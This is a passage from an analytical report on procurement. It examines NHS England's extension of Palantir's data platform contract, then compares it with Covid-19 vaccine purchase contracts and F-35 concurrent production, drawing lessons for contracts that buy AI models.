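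Ninety days before the end of March 2027 is 31 December 2026, which fits Bhayat's December deadline. But press reports put the end of the term in February, and an MP's question in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026) mentions 15 February. If that date is right, notice was due by 17 November, the day after the government announced its decision.

It was much easier for NHS England to stay with Palantir than to leave. Ministers could extend the contract with a single decision, whereas leaving required a new supplier, a way to move the data and retrained staff. The extension option should have favoured leaving, because no extension could happen without ministers' approval. NHS England would also not have been cutting short any promised term, so Palantir would have had little basis for claiming a break fee.

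### The decision of 16 November

James Frith, by then the minister responsible, told MPs that the government would start formal procurement of a new contract in the second half of 2027 and expected it to take 18 months. He called the two-year extension "a bridge, not the destination". Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* that companies from outside the UK will be able to bid, but that Frith did not say whether Palantir will be one of them.

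Frith said the government wanted more choice and less dependence on any single supplier. *Perché la sanità britannica chiuderà il contratto con Palantir* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, reports that he also said the decision was not based on the politics of Palantir's executives or the countries and clients the company works for. Payment depends on use, so the exact cost of the extra two years can't be known in advance. At the contract's average maximum rate, it would be about £94 million.

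Ten days earlier, the Financial Times had reported the review's conclusion that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). That conclusion is plausible, because hospitals use the platform to schedule operations and plan discharges, and a failed switch could delay treatment.

But the review finished in the autumn, so only four months remained. Two parliamentary committees had pressed for an earlier start. On 3 June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to use the 2027 date and either build a replacement or find a British one (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). In July the health committee asked ministers to begin preparing at once, so that a replacement could be ready by March.

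At the June hearing, Coleman repeatedly asked Bhayat whether a new supplier could be in place by then. Bhayat replied that commercial teams were still working on it. The longer the teams took, the less likely they were to conclude that the NHS could leave.

### The decision came before most of the evidence

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The contract begins |
| March 2026 | Imperial College's three-year evaluation begins |
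| July 2026 | The statistics regulator criticises NHS England's claims about benefits |
| 16 November 2026 | The government announces the extension |
| Winter 2026–27 | The National Audit Office reports on the roll-out and its costs |
| March 2027 | The first term ends |
| 2029 | The extended term ends in March, and Imperial College delivers its final report |

The Office for Statistics Regulation found in July that NHS England lacked sufficient evidence to claim that the platform had directly improved performance, according to The Week's *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*. Ministers had this finding and their own commercial review, but they did not have the audit office's report, which was only months away, or the main independent study of whether the platform works.

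Bhayat told MPs that NHS England had planned an independent evaluation when it first bought the platform. It did not award the work until February 2026. Imperial College Projects will receive £700,000, according to Digital Health's *Imperial College Projects wins contract to evaluate FDP* (2026). That is about 0.2% of the platform contract's maximum value.

Coleman suspected that officials had timed the study assuming they would extend the contract. Bhayat denied this, and Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, thought the award had taken longer than expected.

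A three-year study that began with the contract would still have finished in March 2027, after the notice deadline. A contract with a three-year first term needs an evaluation that reports within about two years, even if the findings are provisional. NHS England had also planned to roll out the platform over four and a half years, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), so even a prompt study would have covered a platform that many trusts had barely begun to use.

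The order of the extension options made the problem worse, because the first was for two years and the later ones were for one year each. If the first had been for one year, ministers could have waited for the audit office's report and decided again in December 2027.

### Who uses the platform

By June 2026 NHS England counted 139 trusts as "live" on the platform, and about 170 had signed up. Bhayat told MPs that at the end of March, 117 of England's 134 acute trusts, which run general hospitals, were using it and seeing benefits. The contractual target was 100.

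Figures released under freedom-of-information law are very different. Democracy for Sale reports in *Ditch Palantir's £330m NHS contract, MPs and campaigners tell Burnham* that 54 of the 139 live trusts had not logged in to a suite of Palantir-built clinical apps, and another 46 had used only one of the eight apps in the data. That leaves 39 trusts, or 28%, that used two or more. Some trusts averaged two users a week. The Week puts the number of trusts with no use at 52.

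Both sets of figures could be accurate. A trust can be live without opening those eight apps, because some NHS organisations build their own tools on the platform. The data also cover a whole year, so a trust that joined late would have a low average. Even so, a trust with two users a week has not changed how it works, and the number of live trusts is a poor measure of how much the NHS relies on Palantir.

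These figures also help show how hard it would be to leave the contract. If 54 trusts never opened the apps, removing the apps would not disrupt their work. Only the trusts that use the platform heavily would find the switch hard, and the NHS could have planned for those first.

### Whether patients benefit

In June the government credited the platform with helping more than 100,000 additional patients have procedures in operating theatres. It also reported a 14% fall in discharge delays among patients who stay longer than a week, according to the written answer *Palantir* (UK Parliament, 2026).

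The platform's effect is hard to isolate because hospitals were still recovering from the pandemic and many were introducing other software at the same time. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told MPs that software can shorten a waiting list quickly by removing people who have died or already had treatment, but that the people still on the list may not be seen any sooner.

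NHS England has since accepted part of this criticism. By July it had rewritten its website to say that it "cannot therefore draw conclusions about cause and effect", according to a Register article that SoylentNews reposted.

Some of the critics' evidence has the same weakness. The campaign group Foxglove found that nearly a third of trusts using the theatre-scheduling tool performed fewer procedures afterwards. That is also a before-and-after comparison, and it implies that more than two-thirds performed at least as many. The Health Foundation, another think tank, ran a better test. It compared hospitals that used the discharge tool with hospitals that didn't, and found "no noticeable improvement". This isn't conclusive either, because the hospitals that chose the tool may have differed from the rest.

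The financial case is no clearer. A government infrastructure authority now puts the programme's lifetime cost at £1.1 billion and its benefits at £808 million, according to TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS’s fragmented governance problem?*, an opinion article by a software company's security chief. In April a minister cited benefits of up to £2.4 billion. The estimates therefore range from a net loss of £292 million to a net gain of up to £1.3 billion. Because some of the money was already spent, ministers deciding whether to extend the contract needed to compare the remaining costs and benefits of keeping Palantir with those of replacing it.

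The evidence so far therefore doesn't show whether the platform works. Scobie told MPs in June, "I don't think we know yet", and that was still true in November.

### What the NHS could take with it

NHS England owns the common data model, which sets standard names and formats for information such as dates, patients and beds. It also owns the products it commissions, and it can export its data at any time. Palantir keeps its rights in Foundry, the commercial software the platform runs on.

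TechRadar's *Government considers break clause in Palantir's £330 million NHS data contract* reports the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley's argument that the contract leaves the NHS with no software when the subscription ends. Wrigley and NHS England disagree about who owns specially written software, but even on NHS England's account, a new supplier would have to rebuild whatever depends on Foundry. Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault where customers use the bank's tools. Customers who change banks know what they built but have to leave some of the tools behind. He agreed that the trusts with the least technology of their own were the most at risk of lock-in.

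Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, suggested that the NHS get a warranty from Palantir that the common data model contains none of the company's intellectual property. Getting the warranty before a new tender would be better than arguing about ownership during the handover.

The government has replaced Palantir successfully on a smaller scale. Dark (2026), who works for Foxglove, reports in *Palantir’s UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals* that the housing ministry replaced the company's system for housing Ukrainian refugees with its own, and that the ministry says the change saved millions of pounds. But that was one scheme in one ministry, and the NHS would have to move scores of separate organisations.

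### The disputed 24 months of exit support

Foxglove called the reported four-month problem "nonsense". It said the contract obliges Palantir to provide bridging support for up to 24 months if the contract ends, so the NHS did not need a replacement by March 2027 and could have given notice and kept the platform running while it chose a new supplier.

Official statements confirm that Palantir has duties on exit, but the figure of 24 months rests on Foxglove's reading of the contract. NHS England says the contract has clear terms for moving data and services to another supplier or back to the NHS. A minister told Parliament in a written answer that "Exit Management provisions would take effect" if the contract ended. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, told MPs that government contracts usually include help with the transition.

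The support's usefulness would depend on three details. "Bridging support" could mean running the full service for every trust, or only helping to move the data. Palantir might charge more for it than for the ordinary service. The duty to provide it might apply when NHS England terminates the contract early but not when the first term runs out, in which case the difference between a break and an extension would matter a great deal.

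If the support covers the full service and applies when the term runs out, Foxglove is right that four months was the wrong measure. The platform could have run until March 2029, the month the extension ends. The NHS would also have had more freedom to stop earlier if a replacement was ready.

Ministers would still have had a reason to prefer the extension. Thompson warned that the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform while the new one caught up, so patients would wait longer for improvements. The government has only postponed this problem by promising to end the contract in 2029.

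### When an exit would have had to start

An exit needs time to choose a supplier and time to change over, and exit support pushes the deadline back:

latest tender start = end of contract + exit support − procurement time − changeover time

The length of the first step can be estimated from the last procurement. Bhayat said that procurement took more than 15 months from the full business case. It took 19 months from NHS England's first notice, which *Next update on Federated Data Platform expected in autumn* (Digital Health, 2022) dates to April 2022. The government expects the next procurement to take 18 months.

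A year is a reasonable guess for the changeover. In June 2023 NHS England gave Palantir a 12-month, £25 million contract to move existing projects onto the planned new platform, according to Computing's *'Stitch-up': NHS England awards Palantir £25m contract in closed process*. Palantir then won the new platform too, so NHS England had allowed a year even for a move between two of Palantir's own systems. The last row of the table assumes that changing companies takes twice as long.

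| Procurement | Changeover | Latest start without exit support | Latest start with 24 months' support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 12 months | December 2024 | December 2026 |
| 18 months | 12 months | September 2024 | September 2026 |
| 19 months | 12 months | August 2024 | August 2026 |
| 18 months | 24 months | September 2023 | September 2025 |

Without exit support, the NHS had to start a tender in late 2024, within about nine months of the contract's start. In the last row, it had to start before NHS England had chosen Palantir. Thompson gave MPs a looser estimate of one to three years for an entire exit, with procurement and transition overlapping, which meant starting between March 2024 and March 2026. All these dates had passed by the health committee's hearing in June, so the committee's hope of a full replacement by March 2027 was unrealistic unless Palantir kept the service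 running for longer. Hennessy thought there was still time, but said it depended on what the NHS wanted to buy.

With 24 months of exit support, NHS England could use the 2027 break date. If a two-year evaluation had begun with the contract, it would have reported in March 2026. NHS England could then have studied the results for six months, opened an 18-month tender in September 2026, chosen a supplier by March 2028 and completed the changeover by March 2029. Exit support may be more useful to a buyer than an earlier break date, because it lets the buyer wait for evidence and still have time to leave.

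The exit plan has to come before the tender, since bidders need to know what they will be replacing. If NHS England needed six months to list the data, the apps and the hospitals that relied on them, 18 months for the tender and 12 months for the changeover, it had to start by March 2024 without exit support, or by March 2026 with it. Starting by either date would not have committed it to leaving. A plan costs far less than a second platform, and a right to leave is worth much less without a plan.

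Gill assured MPs in June that there was a programme of exit work. Bhayat then explained that this programme was the contract review itself, which would examine how the NHS could leave. Thompson said officials could not assess the risks of a particular switch until they knew who had won the tender. That is true of the technical details, but officials can list what hospitals use without knowing who would replace Palantir.

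Other NHS policy was making it harder to leave the contract. Planning guidance from October 2025 said trusts should join the platform and start using its main products by 2028–29, well after the first term ended. When an MP asked in April 2026 what would happen to the platform after February 2027, the minister pointed to that guidance. Officials later told the committee that they were not forcing anyone to join and that trusts with better tools could keep them.

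### The same problem in 2029

The new timetable leaves little time for a changeover. If the tender begins in July 2027 and takes 18 months, the government will choose a supplier in January 2029, about three months before Palantir's contract ends. The review reportedly considered even four months too short. If the tender begins in December 2027, the government will choose a supplier in June 2029, after the contract has ended. To leave a full year for the changeover, it would have had to open the tender by September 2026, before it had announced any decision.

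The 18 months might include part of the changeover, and officials can do some of the preparation before the tender opens. The government can also fall back on whatever exit support the contract provides, or on the two remaining one-year extensions. But an extension would break the government's promise to end the contract in 2029. Hegarty (2026) reports in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, an article for Foxglove, that Palantir's chief lobbyist has already told MPs how the company would use the extra two years to position itself for future contracts.

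The audit office's report should arrive in time to shape the new tender. Imperial College's final report probably won't, though interim findings could if the researchers publish them. If the same 90-day notice applies, ministers will have to decide by the end of December 2028 whether to keep Palantir for another year. Even the fastest version of the tender won't have produced a replacement by then.

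## Vaccine orders placed before trial results

The British government extended Palantir's contract before the results of the main study of the platform were out. Governments also ordered Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 before the main trials, but some of their contracts made payment depend on the results. In July 2020 the United States ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer and would have owed nothing if the vaccine had failed.

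Other orders divided the risk differently. The United States paid five more companies in advance and risked losing much of that money if their vaccines failed. The European Union got a right to updated vaccines but ordered more doses than its members wanted, and Britain cancelled an order before the vaccine's trial had finished. A regulator had to allow each vaccine before anyone could use it widely, which gave all these buyers an advantage that AI buyers lack.

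### Payment on approval

The U.S. Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020) contains the Pfizer contract. The government agreed to pay $19.50 a dose, or $1.95 billion for 100 million doses. It would pay only for doses that Pfizer delivered after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, had approved the vaccine or authorized it for emergency use.

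Pfizer and its German partner, BioNTech, were still running early trials and had not picked a final version of their vaccine. Their main trial was to recruit about 30,000 people and give half of them a placebo. They hoped for authorization by 31 October, but the FDA did not grant it until 11 December. In case of such a delay, the contract let the government extend the deadline by up to 30 days at a time.

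If Pfizer gave up on the vaccine because of poor safety or efficacy data, the government could end the agreement and neither side would owe the other anything, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). The government could also withhold payment for delivered doses if the FDA later withdrew its permission.

In return, Pfizer kept more control than the other suppliers. The government could not order it to stop work unless a law or court order required that. Officials could inspect the other five companies' factories from the inside, but not Pfizer's. In NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections*, an official explained that the government also got no rights to Pfizer's intellectual property because it had not paid for the research. Pfizer did have to hand over interim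 and final trial data and the FDA's formal replies. An AI buyer that pays only for results would want similar documents, because a passing score alone reveals little about earlier problems.

BioNTech (2020) announced that the government could acquire up to 500 million more doses, but under the contract each further order had to be for at least 100 million doses and Pfizer had to accept it, though it could refuse only on reasonable grounds. In December, after the vaccine had passed its trial, the government bought another 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, according to Pfizer (2020), the same price it had agreed to pay for the first 100 million before the results were known.

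### Paying for production in advance

Each of the six companies received a first production order for 100 million doses. GAO lists the terms:

| Company | First production order | When the government paid | FDA authorization by 27 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95bn | On delivery, after authorization | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2bn | At milestones, before authorization | 18 December 2020 |
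| Janssen | $1bn | At milestones, before authorization | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2bn | At milestones, before authorization | None |
| Novavax | $1.6bn | At milestones, before authorization | None |
| Sanofi | $1.8bn | At milestones, before authorization | None |

The three companies without an authorization had orders worth $4.6 billion, more than half of the total. The government had not necessarily spent all of that, because it paid in stages and could end the work, but it would have had to pay for work already done. If Novavax's vaccine had failed when 60% of its order was complete, the government might have had to pay about $960 million, depending on negotiations, whereas it would have paid nothing under Pfizer's terms.

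Officials told GAO that the early funding let companies develop and produce vaccines faster, and that it helped Moderna's cash flow. Payment on approval works only if the supplier can absorb the loss if its vaccine fails. Pfizer could pay for its own trials and production, but a company with less cash might never have started.

Comparing Moderna's price with Pfizer's gives a rough idea of what payment on approval is worth. Moderna's first 100 million doses cost $12.25 each, plus a $3 bonus if the FDA authorized the vaccine by 31 January 2021. If the government had to pay the $12.25 even after a failure, and *p* is the chance of authorization in time, its expected cost per dose was 12.25 + 3*p* with Moderna and 19.50*p* with Pfizer. The two are equal when *p* is about 74%, so a buyer who thought authorization less likely than that would do better on Pfizer's terms despite the higher price.

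Several differences complicate the comparison between Moderna's and Pfizer's terms. The government could have stopped paying Moderna partway through, which favors Moderna's terms, but it had also given Moderna $430 million for development, which favors Pfizer's. Moderna also granted a better option than Pfizer did, because the government could buy up to 400 million more doses at $16.50 each, in four lots, without Moderna's agreement.

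Under AstraZeneca's contract, the amount the government owed for leaving depended on the reason. The government could end the contract if the FDA suspended the trials for a certain time or revoked an authorization, or if the company stopped development for safety or efficacy reasons. It would then pay for the share of work completed, plus reasonable closing charges. If it left simply because it wanted to, it would also have to pay certain milestones in full, finished or not. Bad safety evidence therefore made leaving cheaper, which none of the known exit terms in Anthropic's compute contracts would do.

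### Six vaccines from three technologies

Buying from several makers also meant the government did not have to know in 2020 which vaccine would work, because it could order more of the successful ones later. In a statement quoted by Law360, the health secretary, Alex Azar, called this "assembling a portfolio of vaccines".

If each vaccine has an even chance of success, a buyer that orders only one ends up with nothing half the time. If it orders six that succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But a flaw in one technology could ruin every vaccine that uses it, so the government picked candidates that stimulate the immune system in different ways, as GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes. With three technologies, the chance of total failure is at most 0.5³, or 12.5%, even if vaccines that share a technology always fail together.

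Orders for additional doses partly followed the evidence. Pfizer and Moderna each received orders for 200 million more doses between December 2020 and February 2021, as the FDA authorized their vaccines. But AstraZeneca had received an order for 200 million more in October 2020, and the FDA had still not authorized its vaccine by late March 2021.

Having several vaccines also made it easier to act on a safety finding. On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing Janssen's vaccine while they studied six cases of a rare and severe blood clot. The government had been expecting 87 million Janssen doses by the end of May. It was also expecting 400 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna, enough for 200 million of the country's roughly 265 million adults. It could therefore continue vaccinating people during the pause.

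This safety came with a large surplus. By April 2021 the government had ordered 1.2 billion doses. If every vaccine except Janssen's needed two doses, that was enough for 650 million people, about two and a half times the number of adults.

Anthropic's eight or more compute suppliers protect the company if one delivers late, but a fault in Claude would be present on every supplier's machines. A customer that keeps another developer's model ready, as several civilian agencies could when Trump banned Claude, has a hedge closer to ordering several vaccines. Models trained in similar ways may still share a fault, as vaccines that use the same technology can.

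### Europe's right to an updated vaccine

In May 2021 the EU ordered 900 million doses from BioNTech and Pfizer, with an option on another 900 million, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs a third contract with BioNTech-Pfizer* (2021). The original vaccine had passed its main trial by then, but the Commission could not know which variants would be spreading in 2023 or how many people would still want a dose. The contract covered adapted vaccines as well as the current one, but it handled the uncertainty about demand badly because the first 900 million doses were a firm order.

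The right to adapted vaccines is an upgrade option. A country can use it only for doses it has not yet received, so the timing of deliveries affects its value. In May 2022 the Commission and BioNTech-Pfizer moved summer deliveries to the autumn and winter, when adapted vaccines might be available, according to the European Commission's *Commission secures an agreement with BioNTech-Pfizer to adapt delivery schedules* (2022).

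That did not solve the surplus. Another 450 million doses were due in 2023 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission secures agreement with BioNTech-Pfizer on the delivery of vaccines*), and several governments had complained that they had to buy more than they needed (UPI, 2023). In May 2023 the companies agreed to spread deliveries through 2026 and reduce the total (BioNTech, 2023). Countries paid a fee for the reduction and kept access to the latest adapted vaccine (CDE Almería, *Commission secures agreement with BioNTech-Pfizer on the delivery of COVID-19 vaccines*).

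The size of the fee is uncertain. Brussels Signal's *EU scales back Covid vaccine purchases; contract secrecy remains* (2023) cites a Financial Times report of a proposal under which countries would take 70 million doses a year until 2026 and pay about €10, half the price, for each cancelled dose. That makes 280 million doses over four years, 170 million fewer than the 450 million. This 38% cut is close to the roughly 35% that EU sources gave Bloomberg, according to Fierce Pharma's *While Pfizer, BioNTech agree to cut COVID vaccine supply to Europe*. On these figures, countries would have paid about €1.7 billion for cancelled doses and saved about the same amount.

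The upgrade option stayed in effect through both renegotiations, and the price per dose did not rise when the contract grew longer. Countries could receive an adapted vaccine only after a regulator had authorized it, whereas an AI supplier can usually replace a model with a newer one that no outsider has tested. An AI buyer that wants this protection should ask for the right to keep the old version until an agreed evaluator has examined the new one.

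An upgrade doesn't help a buyer that wants less of the product. Poland stopped accepting and paying for its doses in April 2022, arguing that infections had fallen and that refugees from the war in Ukraine had strained its budget. A Brussels court rejected both arguments on 1 April 2026, according to Notes from Poland's *Belgian court orders Poland to pay Pfizer €1.3bn for Covid vaccines* (2026). The court ordered Poland to take its doses and pay about €1.3 billion, and Romania to take its doses and pay €600 million.

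Poland owes €1.3 billion for about 64 million doses (Polskie Radio), or roughly €20 each. At €10 per dose, cancelling them all would have cost about €640 million, but the 2023 deal did not let countries cancel that many, and some countries opted out of the deal. According to Mediafax's *Polonia refuză să plătească 1,3 miliarde de euro pentru vaccinurile Pfizer*, some of Poland's doses will probably be destroyed because too few people want them before they expire.

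Pfizer tried to collect the money from fees owed to Poland's air traffic agency, which had nothing to do with the order. Rzeczpospolita's *Batalia Pfizera z Polską o 64 mln szczepionek trwa. Jak wygląda sytuacja?* (2026) reports that a Belgian court told the company to withdraw that seizure and that Poland has appealed against the main ruling. The appeal could still change the result, but so far the countries that renegotiated have done much better than the two that stopped paying.

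Outsiders could hardly check these terms during the dispute. The Commission did not release an agreement with Pfizer to campaigners until 29 July 2026, and it withheld parts to protect the companies' negotiating position (Watchdog Poland (2026)). The termination grounds are also redacted in the published US contract, but GAO read the original and summarized them. An auditor with similar access could summarize the termination grounds in public AI contracts without publishing every commercial term.

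### Britain's cancelled Valneva order

Britain first ordered 60 million doses from Valneva, a French company, with options on 130 million more. The deal included public money for clinical trials and a factory at Livingston, Scotland, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *UK rips up COVID-19 vaccine contract with Valneva* (2021). By September 2021 Britain had raised the firm order to 100 million doses, with options on 90 million, according to Tidey's *UK terminates COVID-19 vaccine contract with Valneva over alleged breach of obligation* (2021).

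That month the government gave notice that it was ending the contract. It accused Valneva of breaching its obligations, which the company "strenuously denies" (Valneva, 2021). Neither side gave details. The prime minister's spokesman would not discuss the accusation and noted only that the vaccine was not yet approved (Medical Xpress, *UK cancels COVID vaccine contract with Franco-Austrian firm*, 2021).

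The vaccine could hardly have been approved by then, because Public Health England, a government agency, was still doing the testing for the main trial. Britain therefore left the contract before it knew whether the vaccine worked. Other vaccines were already in use, so it may have decided it no longer needed this one, whatever the trial showed.

Valneva and the British government settled in June 2022. Valneva accepted that Britain had used its right to terminate for convenience, effective 10 October 2021, less than a month after the company announced the notice (Valneva, 2022). The company would not disclose the settlement terms, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Valneva reaches COVID-19 vaccine settlement with UK government* (2022), so the cost of ending the contract is unknown.

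Britain could cancel its order without proving fault, a right that Poland needed but did not have. The argument about a breach could therefore affect what Britain owed, but it did not keep the order in force.

### What AI purchases lack

The FDA decided whether Pfizer got paid. It was not fully independent of the buyer, because it is part of the health department, which helped run the vaccine program. But it had said it would require at least one large, well-designed trial that clearly showed the vaccine was safe and effective. Moderna stood to gain $300 million if the FDA authorized its vaccine by the January deadline. If Moderna had judged its own trial, that bonus would have given it a reason to overlook problems.

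None of the AI purchases described so far has a judge like this. The Pentagon comes closest because it has each new Claude model tested before use, but it is also the customer and can relax its standard when it wants a model quickly. The AGI panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on would have been independent, but only OpenAI could convene it.

Vaccine trials also had a narrow purpose, which was to test whether vaccinated people fell ill less often than people who got the placebo, and whether the vaccine harmed them. Pfizer had to give the government a synopsis of its main trial, including the measures and statistical methods. A general-purpose AI model does too many things for one such measure to cover, but a tool with a single job is easier to judge. For example, the NHS could have agreed with Palantir in 2023 to compare discharge delays in hospitals with and without its software, and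 to report the results before the deadline for leaving the contract.

The most important difference is that hospitals could not start relying on a vaccine before the FDA allowed its use. NHS trusts had been using Palantir's platform for two years when its independent evaluation began, so a bad result would have meant withdrawing a tool that staff already used. A public buyer can copy the vaccine rule by not using an AI system until it passes an agreed test. A private company would find that harder, because its competitors could use similar systems without waiting.

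Payment on approval also suits AI software much better than computing power. A cloud company is like the firms that supplied Pfizer's factories, which presumably expected payment whether or not the vaccine worked. If a government paid Anthropic only for approved models, Anthropic would bear the risk of failure and still owe Google and Amazon for the computers. A rich developer might accept that for a large order. A small one would probably need money in advance, as Moderna did, and the buyer would then share the loss if the model failed.

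The buyer would still need an exit after approval. Trials, like AI tests, can miss rare harms, and the blood clots that led to the Janssen pause came to light after authorization. The US contracts with Pfizer, Janssen and AstraZeneca let the government leave if the FDA revoked its authorization. An AI contract could give the buyer the same right if the evaluator that passed a model later withdrew its approval.

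## F-35 fighters bought before testing was finished

The United States agreed that it would pay for Pfizer's vaccine only after a regulator had allowed its use, but it bought F-35 fighters long before their tests were complete. More than 900 F-35s had left the factory before the Pentagon approved the aircraft for full production in March 2024.

The Pentagon ordered F-35s in yearly lots, so it had many chances to stop buying them, but it only postponed some orders. In July 2023 it refused to accept new aircraft because their software was unfinished. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, kept building them, and when deliveries resumed a year later, pilots could use the new aircraft only for training.

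### Building while still testing

Concurrency means producing a weapon while engineers are still developing and testing it. Squadrons receive aircraft years before testing ends, but the tests keep revealing faults in aircraft already built, and someone has to pay to refit them.

Speed mattered because the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all planned to replace ageing aircraft with the F-35. In 2006 the F-35 accounted for 90% of the money the Pentagon still planned to invest in renewing its tactical aircraft, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*. GAO warned even then that the Pentagon was buying heavily before flight tests had proved the design. The Pentagon planned to buy 424 early aircraft for more than $49 billion.

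The Pentagon normally builds a new weapon in small numbers at first, which it calls low-rate production. Before it approves full-rate production, its testing office must report to Congress on how the weapon performed. But the F-35 factory had run at or near full rate for several years before the approval, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024). In 2022, the Pentagon was buying up to 152 aircraft a year, according to Defense One (2022).

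In 2018 the Pentagon planned to decide on full-rate production in October 2019 (GAO, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, 2018). It made the decision on 12 March 2024, almost four and a half years late and nearly a decade later than first projected (Rosenberg 2024). One cause was that a simulator for testing the F-35 against modern threats was years late. The Pentagon could not reproduce those threats in real flights, and pilots did not complete the last 64 test scenarios until September 2023.

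By then the Pentagon had delivered more than a third of the F-35s it planned. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *At Last* called the approval "in some ways moot", though the approval did allow the Pentagon to negotiate multiyear contracts.

### The cost of refitting early aircraft

The Pentagon regularly estimated what it would pay to fix faults in aircraft it had bought too early to benefit from the tests.

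| Year of estimate | Expected refit cost |
|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.57bn |
| 2013 | $1.75bn |
| 2015 | $1.69bn |
| 2016 | $1.76bn |
| 2018 | $1.41bn |

The figures to 2015 come from Drew, a FlightGlobal reporter, and the next from Inside Defense. The last figure comes from an Aerospace Daily article reposted on a defence forum. That figure is about 3% of the $49 billion the Pentagon once expected to pay for its early aircraft, so concurrency looks cheap.

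But the 2018 estimate excludes all planned upgrades and the cost of designing the fixes. The 2015 estimate also allowed for a clause under which Lockheed paid half the refit costs for lots five to eight. The clause was useful because it gave Lockheed a reason to find faults before building more aircraft.

The amount spent on refits also excludes any the buyer decides not to do. In 2017 the head of the programme considered leaving 108 early Air Force jets as they were, because upgrading them would have threatened plans to increase production, according to *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans?* by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste. POGO valued the jets at more than $21 billion. They needed more than 200 modifications, according to POGO's *F-35 Program Office Finally Responds to Concurrency Orphan Report*.

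GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that by March 2025 Lockheed had asked to deliver aircraft with 830 different departures from the contract's specifications. Of these, 475 were still open, some after 15 years. Officials blamed the departures largely on concurrency. They said most were low risk but could not give GAO data to support this.

The estimates also omit the cost of faults that the Pentagon chose not to fix. In 2008 Lockheed discovered that the F-35's cooling system needed more air pressure from the engine than planned. It asked for a redesign in 2013, but officials thought it was too late because the engine had already been designed and checked. The extra wear and maintenance will add about $38 billion to the fleet's lifetime cost, 27 times the 2018 refit estimate. Concurrency did not cause all of this expense, since redesigning a finished engine would have been expensive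 even if no F-35s were flying.

### Why the orders continued

Each production lot gave the Pentagon a formal chance to stop buying F-35s. The Pentagon reviewed its planned purchases every year and needed new money from Congress, although it sometimes put two or three lots in one contract. It had not promised to buy later lots, so it could decline them without paying a break fee.

After 2021 the programme moved some production to later years, but GAO found in 2025 that the programme had not adjusted its orders to what suppliers could support. Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days. The long-term plan still showed no reduction in production until 2032.

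One reason to keep ordering was price. Suppose a factory costs $3 billion a year to run and each jet needs another $60 million of parts and labour. Each jet then costs $80 million at 150 a year and $100 million at 75 a year, so a buyer that halves its order saves only 37.5%. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* reported in 2020 that F-35 prices had been falling. A large cut in orders would have put that decline at risk.

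Suppliers also needed steady work to keep skilled staff. The programme has more than 2,100 suppliers, according to American Machinist's *Lockheed, Pentagon in 10-Year Deal for F-35s*, and Lockheed says the programme supports 317,000 American jobs. Members of Congress who vote on the orders have to answer to those workers.

Other countries had also planned their air forces around the F-35. By 2024 the programme had seven partner nations and ten other foreign customers. Even while the Pentagon was refusing new aircraft, South Korea announced it would buy 20 more and the Czech Republic agreed to buy 24, according to Schmidt (2024), *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Request of the Department of Defense*, testimony by the general who ran the programme. A cut in American orders could have raised the price these countries paid for each aircraft.

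Finally, the Pentagon had no comparable fighter to buy instead. It could order new versions of older fighters, but they lacked the F-35's stealth. Formally, the Pentagon could leave at each yearly break point at no cost, but by the time the evidence was available, it was locked in.

### The halt of 2023 to 2024

In 2015 officials predicted that concurrency would stop causing refits by about 2017 or 2018, and for the original design they were roughly right. The expected cost of faults not yet discovered fell from $500 million in 2015 to $30 million in 2018. But concurrency returned with Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), an upgrade that gives the aircraft a faster processor, more memory and better displays. Lockheed put the hardware into production before the software was stable.

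In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting aircraft meant to have TR-3. GAO found that some test pilots had to restart their radar and electronic warfare systems in mid-flight. Lockheed kept building at the contracted rate and parked the finished aircraft. It was short of TR-3 processors, so it moved eight sets of hardware from one aircraft to the next to keep the assembly line going.

The Pentagon kept unreliable aircraft out of its squadrons by refusing delivery, and made Lockheed responsible for guarding and maintaining them. But the government would still have borne much of the loss if a storm had damaged the parked jets. That risk grew with each additional jet, so the halt put pressure on the Pentagon as well as Lockheed. Officials later gave this risk as a reason for accepting the aircraft unfinished.

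Deliveries resumed in July 2024 on these terms:

- Lockheed supplied a reduced version of the software that was good enough for training but not for combat.
- The Pentagon withheld about $5 million for each aircraft.
- It would release parts of that money when Lockheed met certain conditions, such as showing that the weapons worked.
- Lockheed would add combat software later.

Schmidt argued that the reduced software let new squadrons train and practise maintenance, and freed engineers and test aircraft for the combat version. But the Pentagon resumed deliveries before Lockheed had finished certifying TR-3 for flight, according to FlightGlobal's *Pentagon to resume new F-35 deliveries while awaiting full flight certification*.

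By May 2025 the Pentagon had accepted 174 aircraft that could not fight. At $5 million each, it would have withheld up to $870 million. If Lockheed could borrow at 10%, waiting for that money would cost it $87 million a year, giving it an incentive to finish the work.

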